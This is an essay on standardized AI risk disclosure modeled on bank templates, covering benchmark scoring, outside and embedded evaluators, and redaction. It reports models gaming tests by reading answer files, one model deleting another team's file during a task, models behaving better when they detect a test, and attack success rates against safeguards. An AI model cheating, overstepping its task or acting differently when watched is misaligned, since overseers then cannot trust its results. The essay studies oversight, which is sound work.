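A fixed template for AI would depend on five conditions that bank templates meet at least in part. There must be an agreed quantity, developers must measure it the same way, and someone must check the figure. Readers must be able to act on it, and publishing it must not do serious harm.

Banks have the CET1 ratio because regulators defined capital and risk weights and set a minimum of 4.5%. Nobody has defined a comparable unit of AI risk, so a biology score, a rate of cheating and the number of employees with access to a model cannot be combined into a meaningful total.

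AI developers have no single overall measure of risk, but most bank templates don't contain one either. In CR9, for example, banks report the number of defaults. AI developers could report similarly narrow figures, such as the share of training changes that a human reviewed, and these could be compared across developers as long as the terms are tightly defined.

One of the questions from Charnock and colleagues shows how tight they need to be. It asks what share of the work of running models goes to internal ones, as an average over the month before publication. Averaging prevents a developer from improving the figure by changing its behaviour for one day, as banks do when they window-dress. But the developer can choose whether to measure the work in tokens, hours of chip use or computing operations. Suppose a developer's internal models produce 10% of its tokens, and each of these tokens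 takes five times as much chip time as a token from a public model. The share is 10% in tokens but 36% in chip time:

(10 × 5) ÷ (10 × 5 + 90 × 1) = 36%

A fixed template could solve this by prescribing the unit. Benchmarks are harder to standardize because once all the leading models score close to 100%, the row no longer distinguishes between them. Charnock and colleagues note that this may already be happening to the two benchmarks they suggest, RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro. A regulator would have to replace the test every few years, and scores from before and after each change would not be comparable. It could still keep the other fields the same, such as the model version, the time limit and the number of attempts.

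### One model, two scores

Suppose two developers run the same test on equally capable models, which succeed in 10% of attempts at every task. Developer A makes one attempt at each task and reports 10%. Developer B makes ten independent attempts and counts the task as solved if any of them succeeds. The chance that all ten fail is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or 35%, so B reports 65%:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%

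With only the scores to go on, a reader would conclude that B's model was much more dangerous. A few more fields correct this:

| Field | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported score | 10% | 65% |
| Attempts per task | 1 | 10 |
| A task counts as solved if | The attempt succeeds | At least one attempt succeeds |
| Success rate per attempt | 10% | 10% |

B could explain its method in the STREAM template, but only as free text. The last row is more useful because it gives both developers' results on the same basis, and a fixed template could require it.

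The reader cannot reliably calculate the last row from the others, because the result also depends on how the successes are spread over the tasks. All three of these models succeed in 10% of attempts overall:

| Chance of success in one attempt | Score with one attempt | Score with ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% on every task | 10% | 65% |
| 20% on half of the tasks, zero on the rest | 10% | 45% |
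| 100% on a tenth of the tasks, zero on the rest | 10% | 10% |

A good template would therefore ask for both scores, just as KM1 asks for the CET1 ratio with and without the output floor. The ten-attempt score is more relevant to an attacker who can recognise a success and keep trying, while the one-attempt score is more relevant to a company whose model gets only one chance at a task.

#### Differences that remain

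Even if every field matches, one developer may be better at drawing out what its model can do. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with an invented model whose mean score rises from 47.3% to 52.6% with extra software. With more computing resources and the best of five answers, it reaches 63.7%. A template can record the software, the resources and the hours staff spent, but not how good their prompts were. A developer that would prefer a low score on a dangerous capability also has little reason to try hard to draw that capability out.

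A model can also pass a test by cheating. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. Cheating included searching for published solutions and reading the file that contained the answer. The template could define success as passing without cheating, but someone would then have to inspect the logs. Kouremetis audited 1,518 logs across three versions of the instructions.

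A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better as a result. Delaney and colleagues want developers to report how well their models can detect a test. If a template included a field for this, readers would know that a good score may not reflect the model's behaviour in ordinary use, but they still would not know what that behaviour is.

### One tester for all developers

Some of these differences disappear if one organisation tests every model. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public record of its own tests, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It has 17 benchmarks and 78 model reports, and Gray Swan keeps the questions private so that they stay out of training data. Lower figures are better:

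| Test | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6.2 Sol | Gemini 4 Neon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that one attack gets past the safeguards on chemical weapons | 1.4% | 2.3% | 5.7% |
| The same for biological weapons | 2.9% | 3.3% | 6.2% |
| Share of runs in which the model cheated on ordinary tasks | 0.8% | 1.1% | 8.0% |

The first two rows specify a single attempt, so they avoid the problem with the 10% and 65% figures. The cheating rate is an average over 25 scenarios. These take place in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, a model that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was using.

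The highest rate was 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Chance could not plausibly explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%, but it could explain the gap between Astra and Sol. In 500 runs, for example, 0.8% would be four cases of cheating and 1.1% would be five or six.

Only supervisors can run the same test on different banks' internal models, but anyone can do this with public AI models. A common test may therefore do more than a common disclosure template to make AI models' capabilities and safeguards comparable.

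The tracker's main limit is that it covers released models, not those that developers use only internally. Gray Swan also decides what counts as cheating, and outsiders cannot fully check private questions. Its software may suit some developers' models better than others. Gray Swan appears to have a stake in at least one of the results, because its change log lists a result for a version of Nemotron under the company's own Cygnet name.

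### Who checks what happens inside?

The public depends largely on a developer's own account of its internal models. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders would find that account hard to verify, but they think developers have little incentive to mislead because a written report could be held against them later. The evidence from banks is a reason for caution, since banks rated their own risk disclosures more highly than investors and analysts did.

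Embedded evaluators are one way to check developers' disclosures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, company equipment and space in its offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. METR can see such information and publish its conclusions, but Anthropic can require it to redact certain sensitive findings.

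Under this arrangement, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The evaluators could freely publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. They had the right to disclose these redactions, and they listed the important evidence they could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, which readers of some banks' disclosures could not tell from an empty template.

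Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. SE Gyges rejected the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), a month before the access began, arguing that METR had too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR had over it. METR's ability to publish partly answers these objections, because it can embarrass a company that hides a problem. The objection about authority remains, because METR cannot order Anthropic to correct a disclosure or pay for an audit, as Australia's bank supervisor can with a bank.

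The three sources of information compare as follows:

| | Developer's own report | Outside tester | Embedded evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same method for every developer | No | Yes | Only if the same team covers several developers on the same terms |
| Covers internal models | If the developer chooses or the law requires it | No | Yes |
| Who controls publication | Developer | Tester | Evaluator, subject to redactions |
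| Main weakness | Hard to verify | Sees only what is on the market | Depends on the developer's permission |

An evaluator with access to several developers could ask each of them the same questions. METR has already assessed the internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in one exercise, according to Charnock and colleagues. This is the closest AI equivalent to the supervisors' tests on identical portfolios, though redactions could still make published results hard to compare. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes.

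### Can readers act on the figures?

A business that distrusts a model can usually buy another, much as a depositor who distrusts a bank can withdraw money. Some of the new figures can inform this choice. A company that gives AI agents 10,000 tasks a month could expect about 80 cases of cheating at Astra's rate and 800 at Neon's, if its tasks resembled Gray Swan's. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the argument that such cheating is a warning about high-stakes settings. That may be true, but a cheating rate on ordinary tasks does not measure how a model behaves when the stakes are high.

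Customers have much less reason to act on catastrophic risks. Most victims of a biological attack would not be customers of the developer whose model had helped the attacker, so customers would not take that harm into account when choosing a supplier. Insured depositors similarly have little reason to care about a bank's risks. If a model is not for sale, customers also cannot respond to its risks by refusing to buy it.

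Regulators can act in these cases if the law gives them the power and they know what a figure means. The CET1 ratio has a legal minimum, whereas STREAM asks developers to state which scores would indicate danger and whether they decided this before the test. In one of its examples, a score below 60% is strong evidence that the model lacks a dangerous capability, while a higher score means more testing is needed. Another developer could choose 40%, so a regulator would need to set common thresholds before the same score had the same consequence for every developer.

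A template could help regulators even if the public never saw the completed forms. California already receives developers' confidential summaries of the risks from using their own models internally, and common fields would let state officials compare them.

### Trade secrets and hazardous detail

Publishing a bank's weakness can start a run. In AI, the most obvious danger is that a report could teach someone how to cause harm, such as through a sample question about modifying a virus. McCaslin and colleagues let developers black out most of such a question or give the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which then confirms in the report that it has seen them. This makes reports only slightly harder to compare, because developers can still publish the number of attempts and the rule for counting successes without revealing anything about viruses.

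Comparable scores could also show attackers which model to choose. In a public contest that Gray Swan held in November 2026, 11.4% of attempts against the weakest model succeeded, compared with 0.3% against the strongest. But publication probably helps buyers more than attackers, because an attacker can find a weak model by trying several, while few buyers could repeat a contest with 5.7 million attempts.

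Information about staff is more sensitive. A description of how a company monitors its staff would help a dishonest employee avoid detection, so Delaney and colleagues would put it in a confidential annex for the regulator.

Trade secrets are the hardest case, because the secret is sometimes the figure that readers need. The share of computing power that a developer uses internally is a sign of how far it has automated its research. It also reveals strategy, and Charnock and colleagues warn that a sudden increase could prompt competitors to speed up their own automation. They suggest publishing a normalised figure or giving the details only to regulators and trusted third parties. If two developers each set last year's figure to 100 and now report 150 and 200, readers can see whose internal use grew faster, but not who uses more.

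Under Basel rules, a bank that withholds a confidential item must publish more general information in its place. A similar rule could partly solve the problem for AI developers. A template could specify what a developer must publish in place of each redacted field, such as a broad range for the share of its computing used internally. Developers that redact the same field would then publish the same kind of substitute, instead of each negotiating its own redactions with its evaluators.
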